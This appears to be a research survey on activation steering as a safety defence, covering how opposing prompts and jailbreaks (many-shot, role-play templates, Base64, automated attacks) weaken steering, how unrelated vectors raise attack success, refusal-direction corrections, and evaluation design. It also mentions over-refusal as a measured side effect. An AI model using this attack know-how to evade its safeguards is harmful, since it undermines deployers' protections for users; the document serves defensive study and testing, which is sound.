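These results are evidence against steering with vectors that mark who is speaking, but they don't show how well a refusal vector would have worked. Wu and colleagues' trained vectors did better against many bad examples, but only on rules about format. Fine-tuning looks like the better defence against this attack for a deployer who can retrain the model.

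### Recovery within a single answer

Similar processes could operate within one long answer. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes attention to the prompt falling as the answer grows, while small changes to the model's internal state accumulate. Steering could also fade if the model corrects its answer partway through, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

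Steering made these recoveries less successful but did not prevent them. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, about 95% of its attempts to correct course worked, compared with about half with steering on. Even a successful second attempt could contain traces of the steering. In one example, the model returned to a question about probability but brought in a law of optics.

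Relevant text that contained no instructions also weakened the steering. Steered answers scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when they started from nothing, and 30.4 when they continued an on-topic passage that the researchers supplied. In a long conversation, ordinary text that contradicts the steering might therefore build up and weaken it, even if the user never tries to counteract it.

The added line telling the model to get back on track, in effect an opposing instruction, made it try again more often but didn't make each attempt more likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues also tried telling the models that someone was steering them, and toward what. Every version helped Llama-3.3-70B recover, but the general request to watch for drifting helped most. So a user wouldn't need to know what the vector does to work against it.

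Safety steering may be harder for a model to notice than steering toward an odd topic. The researchers left out abstract steering directions because models struggle to recognise their effects as abnormal. One example was rejecting a user's request diplomatically, which is close to refusal steering. A polite refusal looks like something the model might have written anyway, while an answer about body positions is plainly wrong in a discussion of probability. The recovery rates for odd topics may therefore overstate how often a model would resist a safety vector.

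### Whether larger models will resist steering

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post, argues that this kind of resistance will make simple steering useless. Steering has to be strong enough to keep the model from recovering but weak enough to let it do its work. The post predicts that the range between those limits will shrink and eventually close as models get better at understanding their own text.

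A small experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes supports this. The author asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering the models toward "owl". The smaller models gave the wrong answer fairly easily. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl", so no steering strength worked. On two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that worked also narrowed as model size increased.

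This was a hard case for steering. The author suspects that large models store well-known facts across more layers and with more redundancy, so a single vector can't easily override them. Making a model state a falsehood is also different from making it more cautious. Commenters pointed out that the experiment used the simplest kind of vector, and one reported that a method based on the model's weights showed no clear decline on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods might keep up with larger models, but objected that safety would then depend on continually finding new ones. The author also writes that more elaborate methods seem to work on the strongest Claude models of the time.

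Other evidence for a size effect is suggestive but mixed. McKenzie and colleagues saw frequent recovery only in their largest model, and they cite a 2025 study of Llama 2 models in which CAA became less effective as size increased. But they tested only five models from two families, and say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others, and they suspect that steering earlier leaves a model more layers to correct the disturbance. They counted only explicit restarts, so smaller models may have recovered in ways they missed.

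The ability to recover also seems hard to teach. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, but its second attempts succeeded no more often than before.

Llama-3.3-70B recovered from off-topic steering but responded strongly when Herbster and colleagues steered it toward honesty. This is the best reason to doubt that large models will simply resist safety steering. Resistance may depend less on size than on whether the steering pushes the model toward something it already tends to do.

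## Whether steering makes a model easier to jailbreak

A steering vector can make a model less safe even if it keeps working under an opposing prompt, because it may weaken other safeguards. In several 2026 studies of open-weight models, mostly with 2 to 32 billion parameters, steering for other purposes made jailbreaks succeed more often. Tests with plainly worded harmful requests often didn't reveal this effect. Few of these vectors were meant to improve safety, so the results don't show that steering toward refusal backfires.

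### Three kinds of specificity

Researchers usually check that a steering vector produces the intended behaviour and leaves the model fluent. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that these checks are too narrow, because a vector can also change closely related behaviour. They use "specificity" for how well steering changes only what it is supposed to change, and divide it into three kinds:

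- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as maths.
- Control specificity means that steering preserves a related behaviour on ordinary inputs.
- Robust specificity means that steering preserves the same related behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks.

In their main experiment, they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, such as one for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted the models to keep refusing harmful requests. They tried five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To test robust specificity, they combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts.

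The table shows results for difference of means before and after steering. The safety scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a model trained to detect harmful answers.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
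| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, steering reduced safety by 0.04 on plain harmful requests, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.28 under jailbreaks. A deployer who tested only plain requests would have thought that steering made the model more useful with almost no loss of safety.

Goyal and Daumé III report that jailbreak robustness on this model fell by 35% to 55% across all five methods. These percentages are relative to the starting score of 0.55, which fell by between 0.19 and 0.30.

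The vectors in the table came from examples that included refusals of harmful requests, to protect that behaviour, but vectors built without those refusals did about as badly. Difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.28 either way. The results may be similar partly because the researchers chose each steering strength by comparing how often the model answered harmless requests and plain harmful ones. That procedure tends to select strengths that keep plain refusals intact, with or without the extra examples, but it doesn't test jailbreaks.

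These vectors weakened refusal, which is unsurprising because they were meant to reduce it. The experiment doesn't show that a vector built to increase refusal would also weaken it.

A second experiment had a more clearly desirable goal, making models rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with difference of means raised accuracy from 35% to 52% when the document contradicted what the model had learned. Accuracy hardly changed when there was no document. But when the document was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Steering had made the model more likely to use text in its prompt, including misleading text.

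### Why plain requests can hide the damage

The additive view explains much of the gap between the two safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B almost always handled plain harmful requests safely, so a similar fall in the log-odds of a safe response changed its behaviour much less on those requests than under jailbreaks, which had already made safe responses much less certain.

As a rough check, the safety scores can be treated as probabilities and converted to log-odds. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered the log-odds of a safe answer by about 0.9 on plain requests and 1.2 under jailbreaks. On Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered them by about 1.0 and 1.2. For both models, the two drops are much closer in log-odds than in the original scores. The other models fit this pattern less well. On Qwen2.5-7B, the drops were about 0.2 and 0.6, and on Gemma-2-2B, steering slightly improved safety on plain requests but reduced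 it under jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé III plotted Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the last token of each prompt and found that harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests. They suggest that a vector encouraging the model to answer harmless requests would therefore also encourage it to answer these harmful ones.

A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, so the two groups may be easier to separate than they appear in the plot. Zhao and colleagues separated them along a harmfulness direction when they built AdaSteer. Goyal and Daumé III mention tuning on jailbreaks as a natural remedy, but warn that it may not work against new attacks.

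Steering can raise attack success much more under a jailbreak than on plain harmful requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered models toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering at a strength of 1 raised attack success by an average of 1.4 percentage points on plain harmful requests and 36.7 points under one automated jailbreak. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was 0.6 points on plain requests and as much as 24.1 points under a jailbreak.

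### Steering for helpfulness or a file format

Some steering vectors damage a model's safety enough for the effect to show without a jailbreak. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use for ordinary reasons. One made models more compliant so that they would refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other made them write in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The attacker could only send text and had no access to the steering.

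With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 38.5% of plain harmful requests, up from 2%. The JSON vector raised the rate on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

These results weaken the argument that steering is safer because users can't access the vector, since the attacker benefited from the vector without accessing it.

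The JSON result is the more surprising one, since a file format has nothing to do with harm. Xiong and colleagues think it occurs because a JSON answer begins with a bracket instead of the apology that usually opens a refusal. Both vectors changed the model's predictions most at the start of the answer, and once a model has started to comply, it tends to continue. Zhu and Zhu saw the reverse, where an opening apology led to a refusal.

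Adding refusals to the examples used to build the compliance vector largely removed the damage on Llama-3-8B:

| Condition | Plain harmful requests | Under an automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 36% | 93% |
| Compliance vector built with refusals of harmful requests | 5% | 76% |

(This test gave slightly different figures for plain requests from the main one.)

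It is hard to tell whether the corrected vector still had its intended effect, because the test included only 100 harmless requests. The model refused two of them without steering, none with the original vector and one with the corrected vector. The correction may have preserved refusals of harmful requests partly by weakening the vector's effect.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Steering Externalities* and the work on over-refusal both used vectors that encourage a model to answer or to follow a format. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers a wider range. The researchers built CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and survival instinct, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreak templates.

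Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour and model. The change was usually less than 15 points on plain requests, but often more than 30 for certain behaviours under the templates. Steering generally affected larger Qwen models more than smaller ones, even though the larger models were harder to jailbreak without it.

The name of a behaviour did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect jailbreaks. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect from a more agreeable model. But steering toward coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, a drawback that a deployer would miss by measuring only attack success.

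The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted attack success much better. Attack success rose when the vector pointed partly away from the refusal direction and fell when it pointed partly toward it. Under one of the templates, cosine similarity with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in attack success between vectors on every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, where it accounted for almost none. On that model, the relationship still held for plain requests and for the other template.

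These percentages are imprecise because they come from only nine vectors per model. The comparison between model sizes is also uncertain, because the researchers left the vectors at their original lengths. Qwen2.5-14B had larger activations at the steered layer than two smaller models, so Li and Kasneci used a lower strength for it when optimising their vectors. Longer vectors could therefore explain some of the greater sensitivity of large models.

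### Removing the refusal component

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, a deployer could remove the overlap before using the vector. For a steering vector v and a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

Unlike removing the refusal direction from the model's activations, this edit changes only the steering vector.

Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and the steering vector is v = (2, −4). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2, so adding v lowers a request's score along the refusal direction by 2. Subtracting the component of v along r, which is −2r, gives v′ = (3.2, −2.4). Its dot product with r is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so adding v′ leaves the score unchanged.

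The table shows the effect on two harmful requests if the model refuses whenever the score is above 3.9.

| Request | No steering | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 6.4, refused | 4.4, refused | 6.4, refused |
| With a jailbreak | 5.0, refused | 3.0, answered | 5.0, refused |

The original vector lowers both scores equally, but only the jailbroken request's score falls below the threshold. The correction works perfectly in the toy model because refusal there depends on one direction.

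The correction helped much less in real models. The next table gives the average size of the change in attack success, whether a rise or a fall, in percentage points before and after the correction. The averages cover all behaviours and steering strengths.

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 11% |
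| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 | 19% |

The overlap predicted most of the variation between vectors, but removing it prevented at most about a quarter of the effect. It therefore seems to be a good warning sign but only part of the cause.

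*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* gives two possible reasons. The first is that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Suppose refusal in the worked example also depended on the second number alone. The original vector lowers that number by 4 and the corrected one still lowers it by 2.4, so 60% of that reduction remains. The second is that later layers recreate a push against refusal from what is left of the vector.

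*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* reports that adding one direction steers refusal nearly as well as using several. One direction may still not be enough for the correction, because a vector might also disrupt refusal in other ways.

### Learning which component to remove

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci, who had both worked on the earlier study, tried to find a better direction to remove. They started with a random direction and trained it to keep the model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. The corrected vector also had to produce nearly the same answers as the original on questions about the steered trait, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

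The limits matter because the easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse almost everything. Without either limit, a corrigibility vector on Llama-3.1-8B reduced attack success below the unsteered level but increased refusals of harmless requests by about 50 percentage points.

The table gives average attack success across three traits and seven conditions, one with plain requests and six with jailbreaks. The figures in brackets are for the worst combination of trait and condition.

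| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction reduced average attack success below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and almost to that level on Llama. It also worked against three kinds of jailbreak left out of training. The vectors' intended effect averaged 88% of the original on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than 100% on the other two models. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vectors and stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered models.

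Removing a single well-chosen direction achieved most of the reduction in attack success. In a test with one power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered attack success a little further but more than halved the steering's intended effect. Removing four or eight directions was no better than removing one. The standard correction may therefore be weak more because of which direction it uses than because it uses only one.

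Each vector needs its own correction, which took about 90 minutes of training on one data-centre chip for the smaller models. The learned directions for different traits overlapped but weren't identical. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, the vector raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. They did not test attackers who knew about the correction and tried to get around it.

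Steering toward a safety goal can also weaken refusal, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. In their tests, steering that model toward corrigibility, a trait many safety researchers want models to have, raised attack success by about 18 points. After the learned correction, the rise was less than 2 points and the steering was just as effective, so improving the trait doesn't seem to require weakening refusal.

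Reversing a vector that makes attacks more successful doesn't always make them less successful. In the earlier study, steering away from a behaviour had roughly the opposite effect on attack success from steering toward it. But Li and Kasneci found that some attacks on Llama-3.1-8B became more successful with steering in either direction. The success rate of one automated jailbreak rose by 29.9 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. Overlap with the refusal direction can't explain both rises, because reversing a vector also reverses the sign of its overlap.

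### Random directions

Steering may also weaken refusal simply by disturbing the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added vectors pointing in random directions to models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the models refused every harmful request in the test. With it, they complied 1% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and request. (The first version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%.)

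Across 100 harmful requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, so these figures exclude them. The steering was strong, but on Llama it lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by less than 1%. A check of general ability could therefore miss this damage too.

Vectors for harmless concepts weakened refusal about as much as random ones. The most harmful of them had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, which is hard to reconcile with the strong relationship between overlap and harm in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Both findings can hold if steering weakens refusal in two ways. Some vectors push directly against refusal, while any sufficiently strong vector may interfere with the processing that leads to it. Korznikov and colleagues favour interference as the explanation for their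 results, partly because steering did the most harm in the early and middle layers, where they think refusal forms.

Random vectors had seemed protective in the tests by Ball and colleagues. The results probably differ because Ball and colleagues began with jailbreaks that always worked, which a disturbance could only make fail, while Korznikov and colleagues began with requests that the models always refused, so any change had to be towards compliance. Neither result means that random steering makes a model safer or less safe overall.

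Interference could also affect safety steering, since a vector meant to improve honesty or refusal still disturbs the model. A vector that pushes toward refusal would probably more than offset the damage, but a vector for an unrelated trait might not. Activation capping may interfere less because it leaves many states unchanged, though none of these studies tested it.

Screening vectors in advance is difficult. Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector's effect on one category of harmful request poorly predicted its effect on others. A vector could pass a test on a few harmful requests and have no overlap with the refusal direction, yet still weaken refusals of other requests.

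## What a test of robust steering should include

The three views predict different results when the steering and the opposing prompt both get stronger. Few studies have varied both, so most results fit more than one view.

### Loss under opposition

A natural measure of robustness is how much of steering's effect disappears when the prompt opposes it. Let u be the rate of safe answers without steering and s the rate with it, on neutral prompts (N) or opposed prompts (O). The loss under opposition is:

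L = (s_N − u_N) − (s_O − u_O)

A test should subtract u because an opposing prompt also makes the unsteered model less safe. The fall from s_N to s_O alone doesn't show whether the prompt weakened the steering or only the model's own safeguards.

The next table uses invented numbers. The effects and losses are in percentage points.

| Defence | Safe answers, neutral | Safe answers, opposed | Effect, neutral | Effect, opposed | Loss |
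|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Safety prompt | 90% | 35% | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Steering | 80% | 45% | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Weak steering | 55% | 25% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The safety prompt beats steering by 10 points on neutral prompts but trails it by 10 when the prompt contains opposing instructions. Anyone who expects determined attackers would therefore choose the wrong defence if they relied on a test that used only neutral prompts. Researchers should also report the rates on both kinds of prompt alongside the drop between them, because weak steering has the smallest drop but is nearly useless.

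The better choice also depends on who uses the model. If one prompt in ten is hostile, 84.5% of answers are safe with the safety prompt and 76.5% with steering. At that rate, steering does less total harm only if an unsafe answer to a hostile prompt is more than nine times as harmful as one to a neutral prompt.

Ceiling effects can make the loss misleading. Suppose the unsteered model answers 95% of neutral prompts safely and 20% of opposed ones, and steering raises these rates to 97.5% and 60%. Steering could raise the neutral rate by at most five points, so the loss of 2.5 − 40 = −37.5 points doesn't show that opposition made steering stronger.

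Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering's intended and unintended effects, deal with this by dividing each gain by the room left for improvement:

effectiveness = (s − u) / (1 − u)

On this scale, steering closes half the gap in both cases, so the loss is zero. But in log-odds, the gain is 0.7 on neutral prompts and 1.8 on opposed ones, so steering still looks stronger under opposition. Log-odds are the right scale for testing the additive view, while percentage points show how many more safe answers users get. Readers can calculate whichever measure they need if a study publishes all four rates. Where possible, researchers should also include neutral prompts that the unsteered model answers safely only about half the time.

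### The attacker's access and the amount of opposition

A study should report what the attacker could see and change, because an attack success rate is hard to interpret otherwise. The attacker might control only the user's messages, or the system prompt as well. They might also see the model's exact probabilities, or have a copy of the weights and the steering vector. The study should also report the number of attempts.

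The main experiment should test each of several steering strengths against several amounts of each form of opposition. For a many-shot prompt, the amounts could be 8, 32, 64 and 128 examples. Counter-instructions and jailbreaks have no natural unit, but researchers can rank them by how much they lower the log-odds of a safe answer in the unsteered model. Researchers can also use this measure to compare a jailbreak with a set of examples.

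Testing each of five strengths with four amounts of each of the five forms of opposition, plus a neutral condition, gives 105 combinations. At 200 prompts each, that is 21,000 answers per defence. This amount of computing is manageable for small models. Siu and colleagues estimate that their whole benchmark takes 280 to 840 hours on a single data-centre chip.

The results would show where the model switches from safe to unsafe answers. If the effects of steering and prompts add together, the switching point should move steadily as steering gets stronger. If steering withstands opposing prompts because users have no access to it, there should be no switching point once steering is strong enough. If steering is unreliable, the model should switch at very different steering strengths for different inputs, and its answers to some inputs should never become safe.

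### Rivals with equal tuning

Steering may work better than no defense but worse than a sentence in the system prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. On average, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2, the best steering method 0.543, and difference of means 0.239.

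If anything, the comparison favoured steering. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others, but they tried only one prompt, written by another language model. This result is why *On representation steering* advises starting every comparison with a simple prompt.

Unequal tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 on AxBench, far below the 0.615 for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got them close to LoRA's score by using a supervised method to choose and label their features. When Wu and colleagues developed RePS, they gave every combination of training objective and steering method the same tuning budget, 72 runs on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. Researchers could similarly try as many wordings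 of a safety prompt as they try settings for the vector.

Each rival helps to answer a different question:

| Rival | Question |
|---|---|
| Safety prompt before the conversation | Does steering beat the usual defence? |
| Safety prompt after the user's message | Does steering do well only because it acts close to the answer? |
| Safety prompt restated at every turn | Does a prompt fail because it is far back in the text or because the user contradicts it? |
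| Safety prompt and steering together | Do the two fail on different inputs? |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples | Would changing the weights protect the model better? |
| Random vector of equal length | Would any disturbance of this size have the same effect? |

Placement deserves two separate rows because it changed the ranking in the RePS tests.

### Choosing settings before the attack

*The Assistant Axis* and the tests by Herbster and colleagues used the layer and strength that did best on the test attacks. Results obtained this way show how well steering works against attacks the deployer has already seen, but they may not hold for the new ones that real attackers will write.

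Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter procedure in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They choose one strength for each method on held-out questions and keep it for every later test. When several strengths score about equally well, they prefer one where nearby strengths also score well, because an isolated peak may be a fluke. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports a similar approach, choosing layers on harmless held-out prompts.

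A steering strength chosen on neutral prompts may be too low to withstand attacks, and a sensible deployer would tune against known jailbreaks. The fairest solution is to report two results, one with settings chosen on neutral prompts and one with settings chosen on kinds of attack that are not in the test.

The choice of steering setting also needs a limit on side effects, or it will favour very strong steering. Siu and colleagues reject any setting that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. For one method on Gemma-2-2B, no setting passed. When they dropped the limit, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but its unintended effects often more than doubled.

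### Looking at each input and each answer

A test should report the spread of the steering effect and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, since averages can hide these anti-steerable inputs. It should report both separately for neutral and opposed prompts, because Tan and colleagues found that the spread on plain prompts only moderately predicted the spread after they inserted instructions, with rank correlations of 0.54 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

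The test should also have the model write full answers, not just pick from given options. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes a vector for corrigibility that made Llama 2 7B Chat accept a more formal tone when it had to choose between A and B. When asked the same thing without choices, the steered model replied that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation.

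A single written answer can also mislead. Pres and colleagues steered the same model toward short-sighted choices and asked it to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. The prompt opposed the steering by beginning the answer in the voice of a farsighted person. The steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each, so chance would decide whether a single answer made the steering look successful. Researchers can avoid this by sampling several answers to each prompt or recording the probabilities.

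The test should also measure over-refusal, fluency and ability when the prompt opposes the steering. A defence that refused every message containing a role-play template would score perfectly on role-play jailbreaks, and harmless requests without the template would not reveal this over-refusal. The test should therefore put harmless requests and maths problems inside the same templates.

A test should report the share of answers that fall below a set quality standard, which is more informative than an average score. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that steered answers averaged above 4.5 out of 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence, about the same as unsteered ones. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but an average of 4.5 is possible even if one answer in ten is gibberish, as long as the rest are nearly perfect.

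### Checking the automatic judge

Most studies use a language model to score the answers, and it can score broken text incorrectly. Human raters should therefore score a sample of the same answers, including the steered model's answers to attacks.

Siu and colleagues did this with 100 answers from each of two datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

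κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge agreed with people on 96% of harmful requests. Chance agreement would have been about 50%, so κ is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92. For factual errors, κ was 0.86. For behaviours such as sycophancy, an earlier study found an average of only 0.71, and Siu and colleagues treat those results as trends rather than precise measurements. A judge that makes more mistakes on steered text than on ordinary text could make defences appear to differ when they don't.

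The judge also shouldn't know which answers came from a steered model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a blinded comparison of answers with positive steering, negative steering and no steering. When an answer reached the length limit, the researchers generated it again with the same steering and twice the limit, so the judge would not mistake a cut-off answer for a broken one.

### Conversations, adaptive attackers and newer models

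Short tests miss effects that build up. Siu and colleagues generated only 64 tokens per answer, and AxBench only 128. A model could refuse at first and comply later, or comply at first and then correct itself. A fuller test would score complete answers at fixed points in a conversation, such as turns 1, 5, 10 and 20. It would also compare a user who opposes the steering once with one who does so in every message.

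An adaptive attacker should revise the prompts separately against each defence, with the same number of attempts for each. Reusing prompts written to defeat a safety prompt would favour steering, because nobody had tailored them to defeat the steering vector. Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show how much extra attempts help the attacker against each defence. The attacker also needs to succeed against the undefended model, or a low success rate may reflect only a weak attack.

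A test should account for model size, because the largest model in McKenzie and colleagues' tests recovered from steering much more often than the smaller ones. AxBench covers models with up to 9 billion parameters, and FaithSteer-BENCH covers models with up to 13 billion. In a reasoning model, a deployer can steer the reasoning, the final answer or both, so a test should specify which tokens are steered. It should also score both parts, because a refusal does little good if the visible reasoning before it contains the harmful instructions. Siu and colleagues required answers without reasoning and call reasoning models a natural next step.

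### How many prompts are enough

For a measured rate p from n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a measured rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points with 100 prompts and ±3 points with 1,100. *The Assistant Axis* uses 1,100 role-play pairs. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses 24 prompts for each behaviour, which gives a margin of about ±20 points for a single model.

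The loss under opposition is less certain because it combines four rates. If each rate is near 50% and is measured on its own 100 prompts, the margin of error is about ±20 points. With 1,100 prompts per rate, it falls to ±6. In the invented comparison, the safety prompt's loss was 20 points larger than steering's. With 100 separate prompts per rate, the margin on that difference would be about ±17 points, so the experiment would barely detect it. Testing every defence on the same prompts usually narrows the margin, since a prompt that is difficult for one defence tends to be difficult for all of them.

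Attack studies often combine each jailbreak with the same set of requests, which makes the number of prompts look more impressive than it is. If the 2,500 prompts that Goyal and Daumé III made from 25 jailbreaks and 100 requests were all independent, the margin at 50% would be ±2 points. But answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If m answers share a request and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is:

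n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 25 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 2,500 prompts give about as much information as 430 independent ones, and the margin is ±5 percentage points. Answers to the same jailbreak are also correlated. Because each jailbreak appears 100 times, the same ρ would reduce the effective number of prompts to about 120 and widen the margin to ±9 points. Researchers need more jailbreaks to better estimate how well steering works against new ones, since adding requests would hardly improve that estimate.

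Even if none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which is high enough that an attacker who keeps trying would probably succeed.

### What existing benchmarks cover

AxBench compares steering with strong baselines and scores written answers on how well they express the target concept, stay relevant and read fluently, but none of its prompts oppose the steering. Its concepts are mostly topics and details of wording, so its rankings of methods may not hold for refusal or honesty.

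Pres and colleagues propose four requirements for measuring steering: realistic written contexts, attention to the model's probabilities, results that researchers can compare across behaviours, and a baseline. They don't list opposing prompts as a requirement. Their own method measures how steering changes the likelihood of prewritten good and bad answers. This separates promoting good behaviour from suppressing bad behaviour, which a single score can't do. For example, steering against hallucination reduced the likelihood of false answers more than it increased the likelihood of true ones.

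SteeringSafety is much broader, with 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. Steering for one purpose worsened some social behaviours, such as sycophancy, by up to 76%, so a test should look beyond the target behaviour. However, the benchmark only steers models away from refusal, never toward it. Siu and colleagues left this out because adding the refusal direction tends to make models refuse everything, and because the models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. But those were plain requests, and jailbreaks would leave much more room for improvement. The tendency to refuse everything is a good reason to measure over-refusal, but deployers considering this defence still need steering toward refusal to be tested.

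FaithSteer-BENCH comes closest to the test described here. Ding and colleagues fix the steering strength and then add role prompts, rewrite the template, translate the question or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. They measure robustness by retention, the average probability of the intended answer after such a change divided by the average probability without it. A method passes only if its retention meets a minimum under the most damaging change.

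The results for steering toward refusal with CAA reveal a problem with this ratio:

| Model | No steering, plain | Steering, plain | Steering, Base64 | Worst retention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | Fail |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Fail |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 | Pass |

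All four models ended up close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Gemma passed only because it started lower, so its score fell less. Retention also doesn't measure what the same stress does to an unsteered model. If these small models can't read Base64, they will guess with or without steering, and the test will be weak evidence about steering. The loss under opposition would separate the effect on steering from the effect on the model itself, though it too can favour weak steering.

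One role prompt raised the steered score of Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86, perhaps because the role itself encouraged refusal. The tests use multiple-choice questions, so they can't show whether the model's written answers would make sense.

Goyal and Daumé III reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that none had tested whether steering preserves related safeguards under attack. (Their review is slightly harsh on RePS, which it lists as having no test of fluency, although fluency is part of every RePS score.)

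No study has met all the requirements. The table shows which of them the main studies met, with important limits in brackets.

| Requirement | Studies |
|---|---|
| Several strengths combined with several amounts of opposition | Bigelow and colleagues; *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (two jailbreak templates) |
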